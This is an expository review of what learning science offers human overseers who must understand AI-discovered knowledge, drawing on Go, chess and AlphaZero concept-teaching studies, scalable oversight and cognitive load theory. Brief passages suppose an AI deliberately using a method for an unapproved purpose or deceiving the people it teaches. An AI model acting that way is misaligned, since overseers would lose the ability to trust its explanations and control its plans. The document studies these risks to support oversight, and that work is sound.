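# What learning science offers for conveying AI-discovered knowledge to human overseers

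## What would an overseer need to learn from an AI?

Learning science is the study of how people acquire, retain and use knowledge. Psychologists and education researchers developed most of it in classrooms and laboratories, using material that teachers already knew. AI systems now find strategies, proofs and methods that no person knew, and the people responsible for those systems may have to learn some of these before they can judge what the systems do.

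An *overseer* is someone responsible for deciding whether to accept, correct or stop an AI system's output or plan. The job already exists. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in head scans, where a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and a safety officer watches for slow changes in the system's performance. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseers are typically either experts in the field concerned or people with training in how AI fails. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, quoted in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025), requires overseers of high-risk systems to be able to "correctly interpret" the output. Gaube and colleagues write that to intervene, a person needs both control over the system and enough understanding to recognise when to use that control.

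That understanding is hard to gain when the system has knowledge its overseer lacks. *AI-discovered knowledge* is a strategy, concept, proof or method that an AI system found and that people did not previously have. It counts as *superhuman material* if the system also outperforms the best people in the domain.

The best-known example is a single move in Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history, by four games to one. Move 37 of the second game, played by AlphaGo, looked so odd that professional commentators took it for a mistake, as DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls. A hundred or so moves later the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Google, which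 owns DeepMind, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. (It gave the same odds for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee won, so the figure records how unusual a move is and says little about whether people could ever find it.)

By the end of that game, everyone watching knew that the move had worked, but they could not tell from that alone why it had worked or in which other positions a similar move would work. AlphaGo's skill was stored in the numerical weights of its neural networks, and it output only moves.

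### Four levels of learning

An overseer might need to do four things with AI-discovered knowledge, and some require much more learning than others.

The least demanding goal is to *accept* a result, meaning to decide to rely on it. The overseer needs grounds for confidence, such as a won game or a checked proof, but doesn't need to understand how the result works. For example, anyone who knew that AlphaGo won the game could accept its move 37.

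To *apply* a result, a person has to carry it out in the conditions it came from. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* describes an opening in which a player invades the corner early. The textbook version had a poor reputation because it gives the opponent too much "influence", the effect stones have on the area around them. AlphaGo left out some of the textbook exchanges, and the opponent gained less. At least one professional soon tried the new sequence in an official game. Copying it takes real study, because a player has to remember which moves to play and which to omit, but it doesn't require knowing why the sequence is good.

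An overseer who has to *judge new cases* needs to know which features of a case matter and how they interact, which a copier can do without. In one of the games DeepMind describes, AlphaGo let its opponent take three corners and gained influence across the whole board. In another it did nearly the reverse, placing six stones along the second line from the edge, which gave the opponent strength and influence in return for four points of territory. Go players have a saying that the second line brings only defeat. Yet both exchanges worked for AlphaGo, because the value of influence depends on the rest of the position. In the second game, for example, the stones along the edge kept the opponent's groups apart. A person who has memorised both games but doesn't know how such features interact still cannot say which exchange suits a third position.

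*Noticing misuse* is harder still. Suppose a training program recommends a row of second-line stones, citing AlphaGo's example, in a position where the opponent's groups are already connected. The precedent is respectable, and no one has flagged the recommendation as doubtful. The overseer must know where the idea stops working and remember this unprompted, while attending to something else. An AI system might also misuse an idea deliberately in its plan, using a sound method for a purpose nobody approved.

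This order is based on what each task requires and is not a measured scale. A person who would fail on subtle new cases can still spot crude misuse, for example. But each task usually seems to require what the previous one did, plus something more. Gaube and colleagues give a roughly parallel list, arranged by what oversight achieves. In *handover*, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits; in *error detection*, the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them; in *synergy*, the person relies on the system only when it is right, so that the two together outperform either alone. Error detection already involves judging new cases, because new outputs aren't labeled as right or wrong.

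### Must overseers understand at all?

There is a serious case that overseers can stop at accepting, and that they need very little understanding to do it.

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof line by line. Mathematicians have accepted an AI-produced proof of the Riemann hypothesis on this basis, although they cannot yet follow it (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). In other fields, people can check an AI's answer by its outcome, such as whether a strategy wins or a forecast comes true. Where neither kind of check is available, other AI systems might help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an approach called scalable oversight, which aims to reduce a hard problem to easier ones that people can judge reliably. One AI might assist the person rating another's work, or two strong models might debate while a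 person judges. The overseer would then need to understand only the small question that remains.

Critics reply that these devices answer the question somebody posed, and that much of the difficulty lies in posing it. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a given formal statement, but not that the statement says what people meant, which depends on the definitions. The mathematician Buzzard (2025) opposes trusting AI to formalise definitions in a post on the community forum for the proof language Lean. Buzzard recalls a large project in which volunteers took six months to formalise an eight-page proof about undergraduate-level objects. They took more than a year to formalise the passage connecting that proof to the theorem they wanted, which was under ten lines on paper.

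The same gap between a target and what people want exists outside mathematics. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that when developers train a system on human preferences or written principles, they move the problem into the specification, which may itself miss the intended goal. An outcome test has the same weakness, and it comes too late for a plan with irreversible effects.

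People can decide whether they want a plan without understanding its method, as patients do when they consent to operations they could not perform. But patients rely on the surgeon to describe the consequences honestly and completely, and an overseer who relies on an AI's description of an AI's plan needs some reason to trust it. Replacing a committee of people with an AI that predicts and acts on what they would decide would still require human judgement, because someone would have to establish that the predictions are accurate, including on proposals unlike any the committee has seen. Much of the dispute over what overseers need to understand therefore depends on whether they can trust the AI, and how they would find out.

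The most useful evidence on assistants so far comes from work on *human-AI complementarity*, combining human and AI judgements so that the result beats either alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this on fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, each with a trusted label, and built an AI checker that searched the web and rated every sentence. They ran the checker 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The checker was right 87.7% of the time. Paid online raters, not selected for fact-checking skill, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

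The people were less accurate than the checker overall, but more accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. On those, the human majority scored 71.3% and the checker 60.5%. When Jain and colleagues sent those sentences to people and left the rest to the checker, accuracy rose to 89.3%.

They then tried nine ways of using the AI to help raters. Showing its reasoning and verdict helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so raters did not improve significantly overall. The version that worked showed only search results and quoted evidence. Raters using it improved from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did no worse on the others. A further round with this kind of help brought the combined system to 91.3%.

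Unaided individual accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% in a later wave, which drew on the same pool of raters after they had more practice. The evidence display no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, ratings and confidence together made raters less accurate. The waves were not a controlled comparison, so some of the improvement may reflect which raters came back. But the results suggest that what raters had learned affected both their accuracy and which kinds of help were useful.

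Two follow-ups are less encouraging. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, moved from fact-checking to a mix of tasks that included science questions, long documents and deception. They found that combining judgements added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. When they showed raters the AI's two likeliest answers on its least confident items, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because people adopted correct suggestions. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, many of them about unsafe or deceptive AI behaviour. Human overseers are wanted for the items the AI gets wrong, and on those items unaided raters were right 36.7% of the time, against 20.6% for raters who saw a list of the AI's candidate answers. A second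 method, which split the task into parts, was associated with a similar drop, from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so they do not establish that the help caused the drop.

None of these raters had to learn superhuman material, their tasks had answer keys, and most of them were not experts, so we can infer little from the results about how a well-taught specialist would do. The results do suggest that an overseer's own knowledge still matters even with an assistant's help. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) supports the same conclusion by reanalysing earlier work in which simple oversight methods appeared to succeed. The human judges in that work knew things the models did not, which probably contributed to the success, and this advantage shrinks as models improve.

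Overseers can often rely on certificates and outcome tests to decide whether to accept a result, provided they understand the claim being tested. These checks help much less with judging new cases or noticing misuse. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) give a reason for learning that doesn't depend on catching errors. They value human understanding for its own sake and want to keep people from falling ever further behind the systems they build. They propose that AI models do the teaching, but concede that this is poorly suited to high-stakes cases if the model might be deceptive.

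### Terms from the study of learning

If overseers do have to learn, the limits of human memory matter. *Working memory* holds the small amount a person is thinking about at the moment. A Go player uses it to imagine the next several moves, and soon loses track. *Long-term memory* holds what a person has learned over the years, and is far larger.

Experts get around the limits of working memory by drawing on long-term memory. A *schema* is an organised pattern in long-term memory that lets a person handle many details as one unit. A *chunk* is a group of details that a person recognises and holds as a single item. A beginner has to remember eight stones in the corner of a Go board as eight separate things. A professional who has a schema for that opening sees them as one chunk, which takes up one place in working memory and brings to mind the usual continuations. This poses a difficulty for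 AI-discovered knowledge, because nobody has had the chance to form a schema for it.

Researchers also distinguish *retention*, which is still having the knowledge after a delay, from *transfer*, which is using it on problems that differ from those studied. Applying a known method mostly requires retention, while judging new cases requires transfer. A person can do well on a test of one and badly on a test of the other.

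To find out whether a way of teaching works, researchers prefer a *randomised trial*, in which chance decides who gets which lesson. With enough people, the groups should then differ little at the start, and a clear difference at the end probably comes from the teaching. They often report that difference as an *effect size*, written *d* or, with a small correction for sample size, *g*. It is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

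$$d = \frac{\text{average of taught group} - \text{average of comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Suppose one group of overseers scores 70 points on average after a course, a comparison group scores 65, and the standard deviation is 10. The effect size is 5 divided by 10, or 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who took the course did better than about 69% of the comparison group. If the standard deviation were 20, the same five points would give an effect size of only 0.25. So effect sizes from a mixed class of students and from a handful of closely matched experts may not be comparable, even if they are equal. An effect size also doesn't show whether anyone became good enough for the job.

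Most research on learning used students and known curricula, so applying it to overseers is largely inference. There are few direct tests; in one, chess grandmasters studied concepts drawn from the AI system AlphaZero. Limits on working memory very likely apply to overseers too, since even experts have them, however much information they group into each chunk. A finding that students learn more from a good explanation is less certain to apply, because in the classroom the teacher knew the explanation was correct and the researchers had an answer key for the test.

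## Have people learned what only a machine had found?

The most direct test comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human games to imitate, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its neural network for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held a world championship title. The grandmasters did better afterwards, but how much that proves depends on how the researchers chose the ideas and tested the players.

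### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers at each layer. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights, which they call a *concept vector*. Multiplying a position's numbers by these weights and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

To find such vectors they used the program's planning. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers paired that line of play with an inferior line from the same search. They then looked for the simplest vector that scored the better line at least as high at every step:

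$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's numbers $t$ moves into the better and the worse line, and $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Keeping this sum small pushes most weights to zero, which makes the vector more likely to capture one idea than a mixture of several. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the better line has to score higher by some margin. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

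Many vectors found this way are useless for teaching because they represent things every player knows or apply to only one position. The researchers therefore started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since whatever separates two such strong players is probably advanced. One version was 75 points stronger on Elo, the standard scale of chess strength, so it would score about 60% against the other.

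They then tested whether another AI could learn each concept. The student was a version of AlphaZero saved partway through training, which chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than one in five of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead helped much less. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

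Schut and colleagues' last filter was for novelty. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its vector more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. They ran both sets of games through AlphaZero's network, so the filter shows which ideas are rare in human play as that network represents it. Grandmasters might know some of these ideas but seldom use them.

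The extracted concepts were vectors with example positions and no description in words. Schut and colleagues describe a few of them but concede that their descriptions may miss part of the idea. One concept seems to involve using short-term threats to gain long-term advantages. In a puzzle for this concept, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had picked. The pawn's advance looks harmless, but it weakens the protection around Black's king and makes a later queen sacrifice work that would otherwise lose.

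### What the grandmasters learned

The teaching had three phases. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, which made them worked examples, or problems shown with their full solutions. Nobody explained the moves or told the players which puzzles belonged together. In the final phase, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Because the players' time was short, each got a different set of concepts.

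| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The totals are sums of the four rows; Schut and colleagues do not report them. For the player in the fourth row, the published table lists a gain of six percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 but not 7 of 15. The preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), gives 44%, which also fits 7 of 16. The overall result is almost the same with either count.

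All four grandmasters improved, but five of the eleven additional correct solutions came from the first, who had started at zero and could not have got worse. The other three together went from solving 13 of 40 puzzles to solving 19 of 39.

Schut and colleagues also counted results by concept. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. They report a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of eleven puzzles imply at least 0.3 when it is calculated across concepts in the usual way. The gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, which is still unlikely to be pure luck but is much less decisive. This calculation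 also treats the 13 concepts as independent tests, although they were divided among four people.

A bigger weakness is that the grandmaster experiment had no control group. With the AI student, the researchers compared lessons on a concept with lessons on random AlphaZero positions, but they didn't do this with the grandmasters, who might have improved just as much after studying a dozen unrelated AlphaZero moves. After seeing several strange solutions, a player may start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility. They reply, plausibly, that players at this level look for non-obvious ideas anyway, but a control group would have settled the question.

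The players also solved different puzzles before and after studying. The researchers split the puzzles at random, which is fair on average, but each phase had only four per concept, so one or two easy ones could produce an apparent gain. They report no delayed test, so the result covers what the players could do soon after studying and doesn't measure retention.

A move counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. This standard is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero is so much stronger than the players it was teaching, but it gives no credit for a different good move or for good reasoning that led to a wrong one. The preprint describes grandmasters who mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then rejected it. Schut and colleagues list overthinking as one factor that may have affected the scores. These players may also have learned to consider the idea but not to recognise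 when it was right. An overseer judging new cases would need to do both.

All the puzzles in the final phase called for the concept, so the experiment didn't include positions where the concept looked attractive but would have failed. It therefore gives some evidence that top experts can apply a machine's idea in new positions, but no evidence on whether they would notice someone misusing it.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

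The history of professional Go since 2016 supplies far more data, although nobody ran it as an experiment. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, examined 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. For every move they had Leela Zero, a strong open-source Go program, choose a move in the same position. They then calculated what they call the *human–AI gap*:

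$$\Delta_k = V\big(s_{k+1}(a_k^{\text{AI}})\big) - V\big(s_{k+1}(a_k^{\text{human}})\big)$$

In this formula, $a_k$ is the move chosen at the player's $k$-th turn, $s_{k+1}(a_k)$ is the position it leads to, and $V$ is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning from there. If the program's move would leave a 54% chance of winning and the player's move leaves 50%, the gap is four percentage points. The average gap was 3.52 points and the median was 1.68, so a minority of large mistakes accounts for much of the average.

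After AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, professionals had its moves but could only guess at the plans behind them. Leela Zero came out in October 2017, and players could use it to analyze any position they liked. It displayed candidate moves, an estimated chance of winning for each, and the predicted sequence of play. The gap barely narrowed in the 19 months between the two events, but it narrowed markedly after Leela Zero's release.

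The improvement came almost entirely in each player's first 50 or so moves. From there to about move 140, players did about as well in the years after Leela Zero as in the years before AlphaGo. Shin and colleagues suggest that later positions may be too complicated, and too different from one another, for lessons from one game to help in the next.

To check whether the programs were responsible, the researchers used South Korea's compulsory military service. Men must serve for 18 to 24 months, usually without a powerful computer or much time for Go. Players with access to AI improved after Leela Zero's release, while those in the army showed no comparable change. A statistical comparison of the two groups' trends, in an online appendix, supported this conclusion.

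This is good evidence that something civilians had and soldiers lacked made the difference. But soldiers lost more than access to AI. They could play in at most one tournament a month, and had little chance to study Go in any form or discuss new ideas with other professionals. A soldier who had a printout of Leela Zero's analysis but no one to practice with might have done no better.

Shin and colleagues conclude that people learned from the AI's reasoning processes and not from its actions alone. The timing of the improvement doesn't establish this, because Leela Zero gave players more than evaluations and variations. It also gave them an unlimited supply of moves, in positions from their own games, and an opponent that was always available. Some of the improvement may also have been a delayed effect of studying AlphaGo. And "reasoning" overstates what appeared on the screen. A win estimate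 with a predicted sequence shows that a move is good and what might come next, but the player still has to work out why the move is good.

### Memory or judgement?

The professionals might simply have memorised the programs' openings. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, tested this on 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021, using a different program, KataGo, to rate the moves. They examined the first 60 moves of each game, counting both players' moves. The quality of play had changed little in 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

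About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% had also improved, which copying the program's best moves could not explain. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that appears in no earlier game in the data, yet moves 21 to 50 had improved too. Players had also improved at replying immediately after an opponent departed from the program's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would have run out.

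These tests make it unlikely that players were only reciting memorized openings, but they do less to rule out memory for smaller patterns. A new board position can still contain a familiar corner, and a professional who has learned AlphaGo's version of the early corner invasion can use it in thousands of different games. Some of the improvement could therefore come from skilled reuse of local sequences, which is closer to applying a result than to judging a new case.

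The same analysis found that, before the strong programs arrived, the first historically new move in a game scored about 0.61 points lower on the researchers' quality index than other moves did. Afterwards, the shortfall was about 0.09 points. New moves also came earlier in the game. Professionals evidently became much better at playing new moves, though on average these were still no better than familiar ones.

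*AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* (Treacy, 2025) describes a *Strategic Management Journal* article in which Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied nearly 750,000 moves by professionals. Players of all levels improved, but younger ones improved faster and by more than older ones, and the weakest performers gained the most. The effect was again strongest early in the game. The researchers also found that better moves led to more wins, which is a useful check because the outcome of a game between people doesn't depend on a program's rating of the moves.

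Choi and colleagues attribute the age difference to younger players' digital literacy and greater openness to new technology, but habit may also explain it. Older players had spent decades on habits that the programs contradicted, and such habits can interfere with learning. Younger players may also have had more hours to practise and a longer career in which to benefit. The weaker professionals had more mistakes to remove. Both patterns are discouraging if the overseers of an AI system are the most senior experts in its field.

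### More complicated games

If professionals had absorbed something of how the programs play, the positions they allow on the board should have changed too. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how much the parts of a position depend on one another. They treat groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network. Two points have a strong link if they lie close together and an extra stone placed at random tends to shift the predicted ownership of both. They call the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths *strategic tension*, and it grows when many parts of the board are interdependent. When tension is low, a player can deal with one area at a time, but when it is high, a single move may change several fights.

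In professional tournament games, tension stayed roughly level from 1980 to 2007, began to rise in 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has since settled above its old level. The programs' own games are slightly more tense still. A general rise in skill would not explain the change, because among players of different ranks tension falls as skill increases. (Beginners' games are full of close-range fights that nobody has resolved.)

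AlphaGo cannot explain all of the rise either, since the rise started eight years before AlphaGo's match with Lee. Cerioli and colleagues point out that an earlier generation of Go programs, such as Crazy Stone, appeared at about the time the rise started. But their only evidence is that the dates coincide, and they have no comparison group like the Korean soldiers.

They also found that in games that were still evenly balanced, human error rates climbed steadily through the late middle game as fights accumulated, while those of the engines appeared to stay low throughout. The paper's title is therefore a little optimistic. Professionals now play more complicated positions than their predecessors did, but they handle them less well than the programs whose style they have moved towards. This fits the finding that measurable improvement ran out after about 50 moves each. It also suggests a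 risk for overseers, who could pick up an AI's general approach quickly and then have to judge situations that only the AI can manage.

### Chess without a jump

Chess players got neural-network programs at about the same time as Go players, but the best of them show no similar improvement. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) analysed 11.6 million moves from serious tournament games between 1985 and 2021. They followed the top 20 players of each year, the top 20 under the age of 20 and the top 20 over 65, along with their opponents. They judged each move with Stockfish, a program about 700 Elo points stronger than the best human.

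The accuracy of the top players was steady until the mid or late 1990s, rose until the early 2010s, levelled off, and dipped at the end of the decade. The juniors' accuracy rose sharply in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet became common. Bilalić and colleagues found no significant effect of the late 2010s neural-network programs on the best players, "at least, not yet". They contrast this with Choi and colleagues' finding that Go professionals improved by about two percentage points in less than two years.

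The most likely reason for the difference is that chess players had less left to learn. The best commercial program matched the strongest human's rating in the early 2000s and had clearly passed it by 2006, so top players had trained with superhuman engines for a decade before AlphaZero appeared. Go players had no such engines until 2017, so their jump may correspond to what chess went through in the 1990s and 2000s.

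The two groups of players also differ in strength. Bilalić and colleagues studied the world's top 20, while Shin, Kim and Kim studied 357 professionals of very mixed strength. If the weakest players gain most, a study of only the best will find a smaller gain. The chess researchers also left out the first ten moves of each game, because players at this level know them as established theory. That was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the part of the game where a new opening idea would be easiest to see, and the improvement in Go was in the opening.

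The data may also end too early, in 2021, after two years in which the pandemic disrupted tournament chess. AlphaZero's developers released ten of its games in December 2017 and about 200 more a year later. An open-source equivalent appeared in 2018, and Stockfish adopted neural-network methods only in 2020. Average accuracy might also miss some kinds of learning. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style". If a new style leads to harder positions, a player can understand more and still score no better for accuracy.

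No study has tested these explanations against each other. But the absence of a jump is compatible with what Schut and colleagues found. AlphaZero may well contain ideas that grandmasters can learn once researchers have extracted them and sorted them into sets of examples, but that doesn't mean grandmasters will pick up the same ideas by consulting an engine on their own.

### Passing a strategy on

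An organisation that needs people to understand an AI's methods also needs that understanding to last after those people leave. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, using a game simple enough to teach in minutes. The player makes ten moves through a network of 12 nodes joined by links. Each link is worth between −50 and 400 points, and the player can see only the links that lead out of the current node.

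Someone who always takes the largest immediate reward can earn at most 2,000 points. A better strategy is to accept three losses of 50 points to reach a part of the network where each link gives 400. Seven of those links give 2,800 points, or 2,650 after the losses. The researchers built all their networks this way, so a player who understood the strategy could use it on a network they had never seen.

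The experiment had 1,155 paid online participants, divided among 30 populations with five generations of eight players each. In 15 of the populations, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation. The machines had practised on 1,000 networks in about five minutes, the time people in the same generation took to play six. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from. They knew that some might be machines, but not which. They watched the chosen player's solutions, copied them, tried the same networks alone, and then played four new ones for the next generation to see.

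In the populations without machines, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy of early losses, and four others learned it from that person or their successors. The machines, which had more moves to examine and no reluctance to lose points, found it reliably. In 9 of the 15 populations that began with machines, people in the last generation still used the strategy, though they had never seen a machine play. In each of the other six, at least one person learned it before it died out.

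"Still in use" is a modest standard, because Brinkmann and colleagues classified each population by its best performers. On average, people in the first generation to learn from the machines scored about 405 points more than their counterparts in the all-human populations. Three generations later, the advantage was about 229 points. Between 30% and 50% of the people in each generation described the strategy in writing, although they knew that nobody would pass their descriptions on. So many of them had understood the principle and were not just repeating moves.

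The researchers propose three conditions for a machine's strategy to last among people. It must be hard enough that people rarely find it unaided, it must be easy enough for them to learn and pass on, and they must be able to recognise its advantage. Their pilot experiments show that the range of suitable difficulty can be narrow. In some versions of the game, people found the strategy without help. In others, it needed such a long and exact series of moves that they could neither learn it nor teach it. The researchers adjusted the game until the difficulty fell between these extremes. The result of 9 out of 15 therefore shows that people can keep using a machine's discovery after the machine is gone, but it does not show how many real discoveries would last in this way.

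The strategy was also new only to the participants. The researchers knew it from the start and could state it in one sentence: take some losses early to reach the larger rewards. The chess concepts had no such summary, and Schut and colleagues doubted that their own attempts at one were complete. Under the second condition, ideas like AlphaGo's corner invasion should spread fairly easily because the sequence of moves is short, while judgement about complicated positions late in a game should spread much less. This is roughly what happened in Go.

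The third condition may be the hardest to meet outside a game. About 87% of participants chose to learn from the highest scorer available, and in the first generation that could choose a machine, 90% did. They could do this because they saw an accurate score for everyone. Brinkmann and colleagues also simulated larger populations on a computer. When they made the rewards noisy, so that a good strategy no longer stood out reliably, the strategy failed to spread or persist. An overseer comparing an AI's proposal with a colleague's often has no score, or only the AI's own estimate.

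## How much of a new idea can an expert hold in mind?

The idea behind AlphaZero's bishop move is hard to keep in mind because its parts make sense only in relation to each other. A player who forgets the weakness around the king, for example, can no longer see the purpose of the pawn's advance or the queen sacrifice.

*Cognitive load theory* is the best-known attempt to explain why ideas with many interlocking parts are hard to learn. The educational psychologist John Sweller and colleagues developed it from the late 1980s. *Cognitive load* is the demand that a task or lesson places on working memory. According to the theory, people learn poorly when this demand exceeds their working memory's capacity.

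### The size of working memory

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller summarised evidence that people can briefly remember about seven chunks. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) argues that Miller meant seven as a rough estimate and that the real limit is three to five.

In a common test of this limit, people glimpse an array of $N$ coloured squares and then judge whether one of them has changed colour. If they can hold $k$ squares, they will be right about those and will have to guess about the rest, which gives

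$$k = N(H + C - 1)$$

where $H$ is the share of changes they detect and $C$ is the share of unchanged squares they correctly call unchanged. Someone who sees eight squares and scores 75% on both has a capacity of 8 × 0.5, or four.

Other tasks still produce estimates of six or seven. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared the squares test with a task in which each feature of a figure requires its own key press. The key-press task gave an estimate one unit higher. They conclude that both tasks draw on the same capacity, but that people doing the squares test use one unit for the procedure itself, which a count of squares leaves out. If so, an overseer comparing a claim with a rule has less room for the claim.

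Some researchers doubt that working memory has separate places. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes a rival account in which people can hold any number of items, but the items share one resource, so each becomes less precise as more are added. On either account, a person who tries to hold nine unfamiliar facts will lose some of them or remember all of them less precisely.

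A large chunk can take up no more room in memory than a small one. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment by Chen and Cowan in which people who could not silently rehearse a list recalled about three chunks, whether these were single words or pairs of words they had learned thoroughly. But the learned pairs gave no advantage when people had to recall a list in strict order. They did about as well with eight single words as with four pairs.

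### Where the load comes from

Cognitive load theorists distinguish *intrinsic* load, which comes from the idea itself, from *extraneous* load, which comes from poor presentation. They measure intrinsic load by *element interactivity*, the number of parts of an idea that a person must hold in mind together to understand it.

*A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* (Chen, Paas and Sweller, 2023) illustrates this with the symbols of the chemical elements. Learning them all is difficult and takes a long time, but the task has low element interactivity because a learner can remember that Na stands for sodium without thinking about chlorine.

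In algebra, by contrast, a beginner solving $a/b = c$ for $a$ has to see that multiplying the left side by $b$ will remove the denominator, that the right side must then be multiplied by $b$ too, and that the two $b$s on the left cancel. Counting every symbol, operation and reason along the way, Chen and colleagues find 28 interacting elements for the beginner, but only one for an expert who has stored the whole procedure in long-term memory.

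They count extraneous load in the same way. They estimate that a student has to handle about eight elements when a geometry solution is printed below its diagram, because the student must read each step and find the angles it mentions. Printing the steps on the diagram may reduce that to two. Solving a problem by trial and error adds far more elements, which they say is why beginners often learn better from worked examples.

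These counts are rough. Chen and colleagues write that a learner must at some point process all 28 elements at once, but if this were literally true, nobody could learn the procedure, because people can hold only about four. They suggest that people learn some very complex material by rote first and understand it later, when they can combine the pieces. The counting rules are also uneven. Memorising the area formula for a parallelogram counts as four interacting elements, while memorising the longer formula for $\sin(A+B)$ counts as one, on the grounds that a student can memorise each symbol separately. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing tasks that differ greatly, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

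The gap between 28 and one is more informative than either number because it shows that element interactivity depends on the reader as well as the idea. Nobody can say how complex an AI's proof is without knowing who will read it.

### What chess masters remember

The classic evidence that expertise helps people get around the limit comes from Chase and Simon (1973). *Perception in Chess* tested a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory on another board. In positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four.

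Chase and Simon then scattered the pieces at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The master's advantage had evidently come from recognising familiar groups of pieces, not from a better memory in general. Masters in earlier experiments had remembered more than 20 pieces. To do that, a player with room for five chunks must fit four or five pieces into each.

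Chase and Simon tested only one player at each level, so their experiment could easily have missed a small difference. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments with random positions. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in every experiment except Chase and Simon's. If skill made no difference, the strongest group would come out ahead in at least 12 of 13 experiments only about once in 600 times. But the advantage was small. With an extra 400 Elo points, players recalled about one more piece from a random board, compared with about five more from a real game.

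Gobet and Simon's explanation is that masters know so many patterns, or chunks, that a few turn up by chance even among scattered pieces. In their simulations, a program recalled more of the random positions as it learned more chunks from real games. In a related paper, they support the usual estimate of about 50,000 chunks per master. They also found that players remembered less when a position was a mirror image of a real one, which implies that a chunk is a particular pattern in a particular place.

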